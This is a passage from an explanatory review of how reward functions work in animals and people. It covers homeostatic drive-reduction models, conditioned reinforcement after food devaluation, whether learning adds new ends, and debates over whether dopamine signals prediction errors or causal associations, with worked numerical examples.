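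Rats in their first sodium shortage sometimes press a lever associated with salt, which seems to contradict Byrnes's account. Dickinson and a colleague examined such a case in 1983 and found that the pressing was not aimed at salt. Put simply, one door led to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door and the plain-water door opened by itself; for the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt door opened by itself. When short of sodium, both groups pressed equally often, and rats that had encountered the salt water more often pressed more. Byrnes suggests that merely being in the cage made the rats expect salt, and that the resulting reward encouraged whatever they happened to be doing.

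Byrnes treats the question as unsettled. The difference might be specific to salt, if the need for salt has unusually strong innate wiring. Familiarity can also matter. In another study, thirsty rats worked harder for sugar water when it was very dilute, even without any special experience, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had always drunk when thirsty.

### Reward as a fall in drive

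Need-weighted models take the weights as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive them from the condition of the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose, has a set point. *Drive* is the overall distance from the set points, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it lowers drive:

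r = D(before) − D(after)

The simplest useful case has one need and a drive equal to the squared deficit. The table shows the reward from a gain of 2 units at each of four levels of need.

| Deficit before | Drive before | Deficit after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −4 |

Every row uses the same formula and the same outcome, but the outcome goes from very rewarding to punishing. A larger gain can also be less rewarding than a smaller one. At a deficit of 3, gains of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give rewards of 5, 8, 9 and 8, and a gain of 7 gives −7. With a fixed positive weight, the reward would keep growing with the amount.

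The models therefore differ on which salt solution a sodium-depleted rat should prefer. Suppose mild, medium and strong solutions supply 1, 2 and 3 units of sodium.

| Model | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 to values of −1, −2 and −3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight of +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fall in drive from a deficit of 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Robinson and Berridge used only one strength of salt with the lever, so their results fit all three.

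Keramati and Gutkin's general formula calculates drive by raising each deviation to a power, adding the results and taking a root. Because the reward is the fall in drive, one need can reduce the reward from satisfying another. If drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers, a meal that removes a hunger deficit of 2 lowers drive from 4 to 0 in an animal with no other needs, so the reward is 4. In an animal that also has a thirst deficit of 3, the same meal lowers drive only from about 9.85 to 9, so the reward is about 0.85.

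They also prove that, if an animal discounts the future, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points over time. In discrete steps, this follows from adding up the rewards:

total reward = D(start) − (1 − γ) × [D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …]

D₁ is the drive after one step, D₂ after two, and so on. The animal cannot change the drive it starts with, so it can only get more reward by making the sum in brackets smaller. With a drive of 25 and γ = 0.9, an animal that eats enough to reach the set point immediately gets 25, and one that waits a step gets 22.5. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the last term disappears, so both animals get 25. An animal could then starve for a week and still get the same total reward if it ate enough at the end.

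A reward for each fall in drive, D, differs from a punishment of (1 − γ) × D at every step only by a potential-shaping term, so both make the same behaviour best. An observer therefore could not tell from an animal's choices alone whether its brain rewards falls in drive or punishes drive at every step.

The proof is about the best possible behaviour, and it does not show that real animals find that behaviour or that their brains compute drive. It also assumes that life continues indefinitely, and the two goals need not agree if life ends. The animal must also judge correctly how much food will help before the food reaches the blood. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste supplies an estimate. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the estimate too high, and food delivered straight into a vein is not rewarding because the animal does not taste it.

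Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, let the estimate change with experience, so the animal can learn the value of a drink's taste from the drink's effects in the body. This would also fit the finding that mice learned to prefer a flavour from water in the stomach. They start the estimate for salt above zero because dopamine in sodium-depleted rats rises at the first infusion. Depleted rats with no experience of lithium chloride like it as much as table salt, although it contains no sodium, probably because it activates the same taste fibres. The model reproduces this result, but Duriez and colleagues had tuned it to rats' choices between sodium and potassium.

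Overeating is harder to explain by a fall in drive. Keramati and Gutkin account for why animals eat very tasty food beyond their needs by adding a bonus for taste that does not depend on drive. Their simulated animal then settles above its set point. With the bonus, reward is no longer simply a fall in drive, so the proof no longer applies.

The theory explains preparation for a need that has not yet arisen. Rats that repeatedly receive alcohol after a cue learn to warm themselves at the cue, before the alcohol cools them. If the alcohol doesn't come, they overheat. According to Keramati and Gutkin, a model that only multiplies values by the present need cannot produce this response, because the rat is not yet cold when the cue appears.

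But a fall in drive does not by itself explain the behavior of the rats at the salt lever. If an animal only stores the rewards it has received in each bodily state, it has nothing stored for its first shortage. It has to predict the salt from the lever and work out how much the salt would lower its current drive. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of the theory in which the animal does this, but under that version Balleine's sated rats should also have stopped pressing at once.

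### What stays fixed when rewards vary with need

In all these models, the reward from salt depends on the state of the body according to a fixed rule. In Millidge and colleagues' model, the fixed part is the link between each bodily need and its weight. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, it is the set points and the formula for drive, and in Byrnes's, it is an innate circuit. A salt-depleted rat therefore uses the same reward function as before, with a different input.

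The salt experiment suggests, but doesn't quite prove, that rats have this rule before they have ever been short of sodium. Byrnes points out that rats may occasionally run slightly low on sodium and that their ordinary food may taste slightly salty, so they could have learned, to a small degree, that salt is better at such times. He thinks this is less likely than an innate circuit but worth testing. If the rule is innate, it uses the taste of salt as a stand-in for sodium, so lithium can trigger it too.

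Balleine's sated rats pressed the lever but did not open the flap, which suggests that food had already become less rewarding and that only the value of pressing was out of date. The results therefore do not show that the rule itself is learned. Incentive learning would then be how a rat finds out what reward its own reward function assigns to an outcome in a new bodily state. Until then, it can work for something that will not reward it. A rat's optimization target can therefore differ from its reward function even when that function is innate and constant.

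However, these experiments show only what the function was when a rat's first sodium shortage began. They cannot show whether later experience changes it.

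## Can learning add new ends to the reward function?

People want money for what it buys, but some keep wanting more long after they have run out of things to buy, perhaps because they have come to want money for itself. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that learning can turn means into ends in this way. On his account, people plan by combining beliefs about what each action leads to with a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. He counts any outcome with a number other than 0 as an end. For example, someone might believe that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with a probability of 0.9. If the chocolate is worth 10 and the fridge is worth 0, the fridge is only a means.

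He accepts that evolution supplies some ends, such as food, water and avoiding pain, but claims that experience adds others. Hunger can raise the reward from food without changing the underlying rule, but a new end would change that rule.

### Working for a cue after its food has become disgusting

Rigoli's main evidence comes from conditioned reinforcement. When a rat presses a lever just to hear a sound that predicts food, the sound need not be an end, because the rat may still expect food to follow. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested this explanation in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. They paired a cue with sugar water, then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride so that the rats came to associate the drink with nausea. They then offered a lever that produced the cue without any sugar. The rats still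 pressed it, which they should not have done if they wanted the cue only as a route to sugar.

In *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, Burke, Franz and colleagues repeated the test in 2007 with 11 rats. A 30-second cue came before three flavoured sugar pellets. Some of the rats then ate the same pellets in their home cage and were injected with lithium chloride straight afterwards. After two or three rounds, they refused the pellets. The other rats got the same injections, but on different days from the pellets.

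For the final test, the researchers removed the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain. One turned on the food cue for one second, and the other turned on a control cue for the same time. The rats worked more for the food cue (p = 0.043), and no longer wanting the pellets made no detectable difference (p > 0.6). Twelve healthy rats in a related experiment behaved the same way.

In *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats*, Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger (2010) used three seconds of darkness as the cue. They spoiled the food for some of their 27 rats and again found no significant effect on how much the rats worked for the cue (p = 0.11). None of these groups was large enough to rule out a modest effect, so the results show that rats still work for the cue after the food is spoiled, but not that spoiling it makes no difference.

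Both teams paired the food with sickness in the home cage but tested the rats elsewhere, so the rats might have associated the food with sickness only at home. Another result from Burke and colleagues makes this less likely. They created a cue that rats should want only as a means to food. Rats first learned that one light predicted, for example, banana pellets and another predicted grape pellets, which they liked equally well. Then the grape light came on together with a new sound, and banana pellets followed. The grape light already predicted something just as good, so blocking should have stopped the sound from gaining value. But the flavour was a surprise, so the rats could still learn that the sound predicted banana pellets.

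Five rats worked for this sound as much as for the banana light. They worked less for a control sound that had come on with the banana light and so gave them no new information. In another experiment, which the group published in 2008, healthy rats stopped working for the banana sound once the banana pellets had lost their value. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex never worked for the banana sound, although they still worked for an ordinary food cue. Rigoli concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex lets an animal treat a cue as a means, and that an ordinary food cue also has value that does not depend on this region.

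### A stored value could have the same effect

The temporal-difference rule explains why rats work for the cue without assuming any change in the reward function. After training, the cue has a stored value of 1. The rat then gets sick from the pellets, but the sickness never follows the cue, so nothing corrects the stored value. The first time the rat presses the lever and the cue appears, the error is the cue's reward (0) plus its stored value (1) minus the current value of pressing (0), which equals 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of pressing rises from 0 to 0.5. The cue's reward stays at 0 throughout. If the rat presses for the cue after the food is spoiled, it isn't pressing in anticipation of the food, but an outdated value may be driving it rather than a new reward.

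Rigoli's other evidence has the same weakness. In experiments from around 1980, the psychologist Robert Rescorla paired a light with food, then paired a tone with the light, without food. After he devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Similarly, rats learned to fear a tone that came before a shock-predicting light, and they still feared the tone after they stopped fearing the light. Rigoli takes this to mean that the tone had become good or bad in itself. But when they were tested, the animals had not heard the tone since the food was devalued or the light stopped being feared, so the tone's stored value had no chance to adjust.

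Rigoli agrees that the cue first acquires a stored value, but he adds a second step, in which this value enters the reward function that the animal uses for planning. He thinks it is too strict to object that a stored value cannot, by definition, be part of a reward function, because that would rule out learned ends from the start. This is a fair reply to an argument from definition, but it does not show that the second step happens. The temporal-difference rule can raise the value of pressing without any planning, and Gerdjikov and colleagues suggest that a simple habit may be enough to keep rats working for the cue.

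Even an animal that plans might need only stored values. A chess program cannot search to the end of every game, so it looks some moves ahead and uses a learned estimate to score the positions it reaches. It is still rewarded only for winning. Rigoli proposes that conditioned reinforcement evolved as a similar shortcut, because planning all the way to food or safety is often too complicated. Under this proposal, his reward function includes the learned value, V, from the temporal-difference rule, so part of the dispute is about terminology.

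An experiment on brain-damaged rats gives some support to the idea that learned values are stored separately. Burke and colleagues found that rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala learned normally to respond to a cue that predicted food, but would not work to produce the cue. Food could evidently still train these rats even though the cue could not, which would be surprising if learning had simply added the cue to the circuit through which food is rewarding. However, the researchers damaged the amygdala before training, so the damage may have prevented the cue from becoming an end rather than removed a stored value. The damage also reached the neighbouring central nucleus in many of the rats.

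Rigoli suggests that longer training might make a cue's value less dependent on the food it signals, just as it makes lever pressing less dependent on the food. Holland found no such effect on rats' ordinary responses to a food cue. Even after extended training, spoiling the food still changed those responses. But responding to a cue is different from working to produce it, and the effect of extended training on working for a cue is unknown.

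### What happens if the food never comes back

The two readings differ most when the cue keeps appearing without food. The table compares a rat that has only a stored value of 1 for the cue with a rat that receives a reward of 1 from the cue itself. The learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting.

| Press | Stored value of the cue before the press | Value of pressing afterwards, if the cue has only a stored value | Value of pressing afterwards, if the cue is an end |
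|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.97 |

The two rats behave the same way after one press. Later, the first loses interest, while the second keeps pressing indefinitely. The second rat might even give up meals for the cue, because the cue is now part of its reward function and competes with food.

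Rigoli reports that animals gradually stop working for a cue that repeatedly comes without anything innately good, as expected if they had stored a value for it. He doubts that the cue has lost its value, however, because a response that has disappeared in one experimental chamber often returns in another, and sometimes in the same chamber after a delay. Those findings come from simpler conditioning experiments, and he notes that nobody has established whether the same happens when animals work for a cue. Even if it does, that would not prove that the cue is an end, because a rat might store one value for the cue in the chamber where food stopped coming and another for the cue everywhere else.

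The decline can be slow. In a separate group of 36 rats, Gerdjikov and colleagues found that the animals pressed a lever that produced darkness more than one that did nothing. They did so in half-hour tests on each of four days, although no food came. Every rat also received amphetamine on three of those days, but the drug's effect was clear only on the first. A stored value could explain the lasting preference if it changes slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01, a value of 1 would still be about 0.37 after 100 cues without food. The rats were also used to dark periods without food, because food had followed only a third of them for most of the training.

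Rigoli also points to people's ethical values, which form largely in childhood and adolescence and then change little over a much longer period than any rat experiment covers. But an adult who values honesty usually still gets approval for it, so the persistence of this value does not show that honesty would remain an end without any support.

A learned end need not be permanent, since if experience can add something to the reward function, it can presumably remove it too. But if the supposed reward rises and falls with exactly the same prediction errors as V, calling it a reward adds nothing to the explanation. To show that a cue had become an end, an experimenter would have to present it without food many times and in many places, until its stored value should be close to 0, and then show that it could still train an action the rat had never performed.

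### Taking over other people's ends

Rigoli also proposes that people adopt ends by seeing others pursue them, which he calls *imitative incentive learning*. The new end does not have to be paired with anything rewarding. In the psychologist Albert Bandura's experiments of the early 1960s, children who watched an adult attack a doll were later more likely to attack it themselves. Rigoli suggests that these children had come to want to damage the doll. Children may instead copy an adult's movements automatically, or imitate the adult to bond, but Rigoli thinks neither explanation works well when a child is alone and pursues what the adult seemed to want.

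By his own assessment, most of the relevant studies leave room for another explanation:

- People who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money more themselves, but only if they had cared about money beforehand.
- After making choices for a partner about smaller rewards now or larger ones later, people's own preferences moved towards the partner's. They had received feedback on every choice, however, and the partner's approval may have been a reward.
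- Gamblers favoured a picture after they saw someone else choose it, perhaps because they took the choice as a tip about which picture paid.

Rigoli thinks the best evidence is a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what the others did to earn them. Afterwards, the discs did improve performance. The children had never exchanged a disc for anything, so he concludes that the discs had become an end in themselves.

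The experiment shows that watching others changed the effect of the disc, but it is less clear what the children believed about it. They could have guessed that discs were good for something, or that getting one meant doing well. By the standard Rigoli applies to cues, discs became a new end only if the children would keep working for them after learning that they lead to nothing, and he reports no such test. An innate reward for having what other children have would also explain the result. In that case, watching only showed each child what the others had.

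### Reward for getting closer to a goal

People also learn from outcomes that nobody else wants and that have never come with food or praise. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield proposed in 2019 that people generate the reward for such outcomes themselves. Their argument starts from a problem they call the reward paradox. A video game gives a learning program its score, but an animal has to work out for itself what a sensation such as the taste of an apple is worth.

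One proposal keeps the brain's innate mechanisms for needs such as hunger and extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory of drive to goals that people acquire. Under it, people learn new set points for things like financial security, moral worth or professional status, and getting closer to a set point is rewarding. This would explain why people work hard to solve a puzzle or climb a mountain when finishing is the only apparent reward, and why they sometimes complete a task that they know will leave them worse off.

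Suppose someone has savings of 4,000 pounds and wants 10,000. A gift of 3,000 reduces the distance to the goal from 6,000 to 3,000, so it is rewarding. If the goal were 4,000, the same gift would increase the distance from 0 to 3,000, so under the theory it should be unpleasant. It makes sense for too much salt or body heat to be unpleasant, but few people would mind the gift. For money, at least, the theory probably needs to count only shortfalls.

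Brain imaging supports the idea that reward signals depend on goals. In *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) used abstract images as goals, and people had seen each image only once. People could learn which actions to choose by reaching these goals instead of receiving rewards, and reaching them produced reward-like signals in dopamine circuits. Activity in the prefrontal cortex suggested that this region might help shape the signals. In other research, people sometimes had to pick the best option and sometimes the worst. Brain activity mainly tracked how well an option fitted the instruction, although separate signals tracked how rewarding it was.

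These findings do not require the reward function to change. An innate rule could assign a reward of 1 to any outcome that matches the current goal and 0 to any other. If the goal is a blue pattern on one trial and a red pattern on the next, the same rule gives the blue pattern a reward of 1 and then 0, just as food is more rewarding to a hungry rat than to a full one. Otherwise, the brain would have to add the blue pattern to its reward function and remove it moments later. For such short-lived goals, the fixed rule is the simpler explanation.

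People might also pursue the goal as a means to some other reward. Rigoli warns that someone who follows instructions in a laboratory may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or impress the experimenter. Matching the pattern would then predict one of these rewards, as a sound predicts a pellet. Dopamine neurons respond to both the sound and an unexpected pellet, so a reward-like signal in these circuits cannot show whether the goal is an end or a means.

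If a fixed rule makes outcomes rewarding when they serve a person's current goals, we still need to explain how people choose those goals, and the explanation risks a regress if that choice also depends on reward. The rule is also general enough to fit almost any new end by treating it as a goal. It does make one testable prediction, that an outcome should stop being rewarding as soon as the person drops the goal. If someone gave up trying to become rich but still found each increase in savings rewarding, the current goal could not explain that reward. An experimenter would then have to find out whether the money had become an end or only kept a value stored earlier.

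## Does the brain store learned values at all?

Anyone who says that a cue or a sum of money has kept a value from earlier experience is assuming that the brain stores values. People's choices alone do not prove that it does. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman compared people's choices to the shots of a skilled billiards player, who plays as if she had worked out the geometry but need not have done so. In 2021 Hayden and Niv argued in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain usually chooses without calculating values, although it can calculate them when it has to.

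They use "value" to mean the worth of a single item, such as an orange, on a scale that also covers water, money and free time. This is closer to the reward r than to V, the estimate of all the reward still to come. But their alternative would also eliminate the stored value for each action that many models of learning use to explain choice.

### Neurons that seem to signal value

Much of the evidence for values comes from the orbitofrontal cortex. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found neurons there that fired more for the better of two rewards. But a neuron responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A reward's worth should not depend on what else is available, so Hayden and Niv think these neurons signal a preference, which is the result of a comparison. The neurons might instead signal worth but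 rescale their firing to the range of rewards available. In some later experiments, neurons' responses changed less with the alternatives.

A neuron might also signal which item is on offer rather than its value. Rich and Wallis (2016) showed monkeys pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice. A computer could tell from the brain recordings which amount was on offer, but it could have done so even if the brain represented the four amounts as unrelated labels. Hayden and Niv suggest showing two 0.05-millilitre pictures together. If the neurons signal value, their activity should resemble the response to a single 0.10-millilitre picture. As far as they knew, nobody had done this.

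Researchers can also make people choose an item more often just by drawing attention to it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with the preference. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything else that affects choices will also correlate with the value they infer. These objections weaken the evidence for values in this region, but they do not show that the brain has none.

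### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

An animal could learn a policy directly, by adjusting how likely it is to take each action. Consider again the maze with food worth 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The rat stores one number, θ, which sets its probability p of turning left:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

At first θ is 0 and p is 0.5. After each run, the rat adjusts θ using R, the total reward that followed the turn:

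after a left turn, θ becomes θ + α × R × (1 − p)

after a right turn, θ becomes θ − α × R × p

The factors 1 − p and p stop the rat from favouring a turn just because it makes that turn more often. With a learning rate α of 1 and no discounting, a first turn to the left raises θ to 0.5 and p to about 0.62. If the rat then goes right, θ falls by 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31, to 0.19, and p falls to about 0.55. Both foods strengthened the turn that led to them, but the better food did so more. Over many runs the average change in θ is positive, and the rat comes to turn left almost every time.

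The rat never stores 1 or 0.5. If the food on the right were worth 0.9, θ would rise more slowly, but the rat would still end up going left. Hayden and Niv give an example with four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These strengths don't show how the first action compares with the second, and the two best actions have very different strengths even though they bring the same amount of juice.

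In two experiments, people seemed to learn this way. Li and Daw (2011) showed people the results of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. People's choices and brain activity suggested that they adjusted their preferences for the two options in opposite directions, as a policy learner would, instead of estimating each option's value separately.

In the other experiment, Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn which of two options brought rewards more often and which of two others brought punishments less often. Later, people tended to prefer the better punishing option to the worse rewarding one. A policy learner would make this mistake because it had learned to choose that punishing option and avoid that rewarding one. But a brain that stored values relative to each pair's average could make the same mistake. If the rewarding options were worth 0.75 and 0.25 and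 the punishing ones −0.25 and −0.75, the better option in each pair would have a relative value of 0.25 and the worse one −0.25.

### Does a policy learner still need values?

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that a policy learner needs values to learn, even if it can act without them. In the maze, the turn brings no reward, because the food comes one step later. If the rat used only the immediate reward, R would be 0 after every turn and θ would never change. The rat has to use the total reward that follows the turn, which is a sample of the turn's value from a single run. Fox and Loewenstein call such values "volatile" because the rat can discard them after each update.

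They think many experiments make this requirement hard to see. In a typical task, a person picks one of two options and gets the outcome immediately, so the value equals the expected reward. They also point out that value is part of the problem these methods are meant to solve, because the goal is to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards whichever learning method is used. But if real animals discount differently or dislike risk, value in this standard sense may not exist, although a policy learner could still work if it had some way to score a whole run.

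Their reply depends on defining "value" broadly. R is a total of rewards the rat has already received, whereas V is a prediction. If a rat used R once and then forgot it, the rat would store no predictions of reward. But it would have to remember the whole run until the rewards had arrived, which the temporal-difference rule makes unnecessary.

The simple policy learner also fails to explain some of what rats do. When food stops coming, R is 0 and θ stays the same, so the learner would carry on indefinitely unless effort counted as a punishment, whereas real rats give up. Rats also learn to press a lever that produces only a cue for food, even after the food has become disgusting to them. The simple learner would not learn to do this, because its total reward for pressing is 0 when there is no food. Something the rats learned about the cue must be able to train the new action.

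A learner with both a policy and stored values can do this. In the actor-critic method, which Hayden and Niv also discuss, one part stores the value of each situation and computes prediction errors, and the other uses those errors to adjust the policy. The cue then has a value that can train pressing, and missing food causes a negative error. This method stores V but no values for individual actions. In Campbell and colleagues' mice, the activity of some neurons in the nucleus accumbens came to resemble V, and those neurons could belong to such a system. The case against values is therefore stronger for actions than for situations.

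### Values in the division of possibilities

Any stored value or policy depends on how the animal divides the world into situations and actions. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that this division, called a state space, can itself hold some of what a person values. She uses "values" in the everyday sense of what someone cares about.

Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that meat and dairy must be kept apart, and her feelings match her new beliefs. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" Aronowitz argues that Masha still values part of her former religious life, because the question influences what she eats.

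Suppose that Masha would enjoy four dishes by the following amounts.

| | Meat | Dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Spicy | 8 | 4 |
| Mild | 2 | 2 |

If she first chooses between meat and dairy, she picks meat, which averages 5 against 3 for dairy, and she may then cook the mild meat dish because she has the ingredients. If she first chooses between spicy and mild, she picks spicy, which averages 6 against 2 for mild, and she may end up with the spicy dairy dish. She likes each dish just as much in both cases. Someone who compared all four dishes would choose the spicy meat whichever question came first, so Aronowitz limits her argument to agents who cannot consider everything.

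One could object that Masha has only kept an old habit of sorting food. A division that simply followed from a person's current values and beliefs would add nothing to them. Aronowitz accepts that divisions could in principle work this way, but says that people's divisions also come from other sources, such as the layout of places and beliefs they have since given up. The example shows that changing what someone finds rewarding may leave part of their earlier learning in place. Whether that learning counts as a value depends on whether caring about something requires more than letting it shape one's choices.

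In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that arrives at a particular time, and the learner does not need a category for whatever produced it. An innate circuit could therefore reward Masha for a meal no matter how she had classified the food.

### Does dopamine signal causes instead of errors?

The division into situations is also central to a dispute about dopamine. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals mostly learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Their model, ANCCR (short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), measures whether a cue precedes reward more often than chance would predict. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often reward follows the cue:

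P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The probability that a cue came before a reward can be very different from the probability that a reward will follow the cue. If a cue comes before every reward but only one cue in ten leads to a reward, the first probability is 100 per cent and the second is 10 per cent. In this model, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

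Jeong and colleagues compared ANCCR with the temporal-difference rule in eleven tests, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In the first, mice with no experience of sugar water received drops of it at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A drop is most surprising when the mouse does not expect it at all, so a prediction error should be largest at the start and then shrink a little. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, as ANCCR predicts. The researchers argue that slow learning of the drink's worth does not explain this growth, because the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. But the drink's value could still have risen as they learned what sugar does in the gut.

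Several other results also went against the temporal-difference rule:

- When the researchers lengthened the delay between a tone and sugar water from 3 to 9 seconds, the mice changed the timing of their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone did not fall significantly.
- When the sugar water stopped coming, the dopamine response to the tone outlasted the licking.
- Mice learned about the first of two cues even when the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. The rule predicted that they would not learn.

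Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the rule only with conventional assumptions about how mice divide time into situations. Nobody knows how mice do this, so the rule might fit the data under a different division.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports such a division in a different task. The researchers trained 30 mice with two odours. Water followed odour A 75 per cent of the time and never followed odour B, and on other trials nothing happened. One group then continued as before. A second group also got water without warning on 75 per cent of the empty trials. A third group got the same extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

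| | No extra water | Unannounced extra water | Extra water after odour C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of water after odour A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Chance of water on other trials | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of water that odour A preceded | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Licking at odour A | Unchanged | Fell | Unchanged |
| Dopamine response to odour A | Not recorded | Fell | Fell less |

The two groups with extra water had the same probability of water following odour A and the same probability of odour A preceding water, but they behaved differently. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none produced the right pattern.

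The temporal-difference rule can explain the difference if the time between trials also has a value. The dopamine response to odour A is then γV(next) − V(now), where V(now) is the value of waiting. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable because water could come at any moment. If another odour always comes first, the water is further away in time, so V(now) rises less. With invented numbers, if γV(next) is 0.7 and V(now) rises from 0.2 to 0.45, the response falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If V(now) rises only to 0.25, the response falls only to 0.45.

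A version of the model that ignored the waiting time wrongly predicted no change in either group, and one with perfect timing wrongly predicted a similar fall in both. The best version divided the waiting time into an early and a late period, with the mouse becoming more confident over time that it was in the late one. The licking also fitted this version, since mice in the group with unannounced water stopped licking after odour B and slowly started again as the next trial approached. A neural network that learned only from prediction errors developed a similar division without the researchers building it in.

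### A reply from the causal account

In a later preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) suggest that mice treat odours A and C as alike because both come before water. In their account, when odour C precedes the extra water, the mouse's memory that "an odour comes before water" survives and protects its response to odour A. They add that the mice learned about odour C unusually fast, which supports this idea, but the original model did not include any such link between the odours.

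They also report a new test. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. Some mice then heard only tone A, without sugar water, until they stopped responding to it. Others heard both tones in a mixed order, and only tone B still led to sugar water. Later, when tone A led to sugar water again, the first group started responding to it within a few trials. The second group took about as long as they had when first learning, and 40 per cent of them never responded to tone A again.

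To explain this, ANCCR proposes that the mouse looks back at what came before sugar water only when sugar water arrives. If none comes, its memory that tone A came before sugar water survives. Each reward after tone B weakens that memory because tone A did not come first. In another group, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons whenever tone B's reward arrived, and the mice relearned tone A quickly. Mice also relearned tone A slowly if they heard it alone for five days and got rewards with tone B only in later sessions. The basic temporal-difference rule has trouble with this result because it predicts that rewards after tone B should not affect what the mouse has stored about an absent tone A.

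In more elaborate prediction-error models, an animal can infer that it is in a new context and so keep its old memory for later. One of these models matched the difference between the first two groups but did not predict the effect of suppressing dopamine. The neural network that Qian and colleagues used did not match even the difference between the first two groups.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports another problem for the usual models. The amount mice learned from each pairing of cue and reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so over a fixed period they learned as much from a few pairings as from many. A temporal-difference model with a constant learning rate does not predict this, but one whose learning rate depended on the time between rewards might.

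Neither ANCCR as first proposed nor Qian and colleagues' network fits all of these results. Each side can explain the other's evidence better by changing its assumptions about which events or moments a mouse treats as the same. Experiments that measured these groupings independently would be a fairer test than more comparisons in which each side can choose the groupings after seeing the results.

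### What remains of the innate and learned halves

If the brain stores no values, r and V cannot both be quantities in the brain, but there would still be a distinction between innate training signals and whatever they train. The simple policy learner stores only θ, but it still needs food to be rewarding in order to adjust θ. Jeong and colleagues likewise treat some stimuli as innately meaningful, while others become meaningful when the animal learns that they cause something that already is. The animal could learn a policy, a memory of causes or a way of dividing up situations.

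In that case, the experiments on separate sources would need a different interpretation. If silencing neurons removed a learned preference but left food rewarding, the neurons might have stored a policy rather than a value. The result would still separate what the animal had learned from the signal that trained it.

Hayden and Niv's argument also applies to innate rewards, because they doubt that the brain puts food, water and everything else on one scale. Evidence that signals about water and nutrients reach partly different dopamine neurons is consistent with their view. If they are right, a single reward function might be only a theorist's summary of several innate signals.

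However, these signals have to affect the same choices. If a pellet raises the probability of an action twice as much as a drop of water does, a pellet counts as two drops for that animal, even if no neuron signals the worth of either. If evolution fixed that ratio for each state of hunger and thirst, the brain would have an innate rule for trading food against water without storing any values.

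## In what sense does a reward circuit have an objective?

An innate rule for trading off food against water would rank outcomes before an animal had learned anything. Such a rule could reasonably be called an objective, though the word can be used to make three different claims. The circuit that detects sugar in the gut shows how some of these claims can be true when others are false.

Saying that a reward circuit has an objective can be a claim about evolution. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts. In the same sense, the *evolutionary function* of the sugar circuit is presumably to make animals eat things that supply energy.

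Another claim is that a signal is a *training criterion*, meaning that learning tends to change behaviour in whatever direction brings more of the signal. For example, when a mouse drinks from the left bottle and gets more of the gut signal than it expected, it will drink there more often.

The last claim is about the animal's optimization target, which is whatever the animal represents and tries to bring about. A mouse that knows where the sugar water is may be trying to get the drink in the left bottle, without representing energy or its own nerve signals.

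| What happens | Does the mouse gain energy? | Does the sugar circuit send its signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose reaches the gut | Yes | Yes |
| MDG, the sugar that the body cannot burn, reaches the gut | No | Yes |
| Fructose reaches the gut | Yes | No |
| Light activates the gut's sensor cells while the mouse drinks sucralose | No | Yes |

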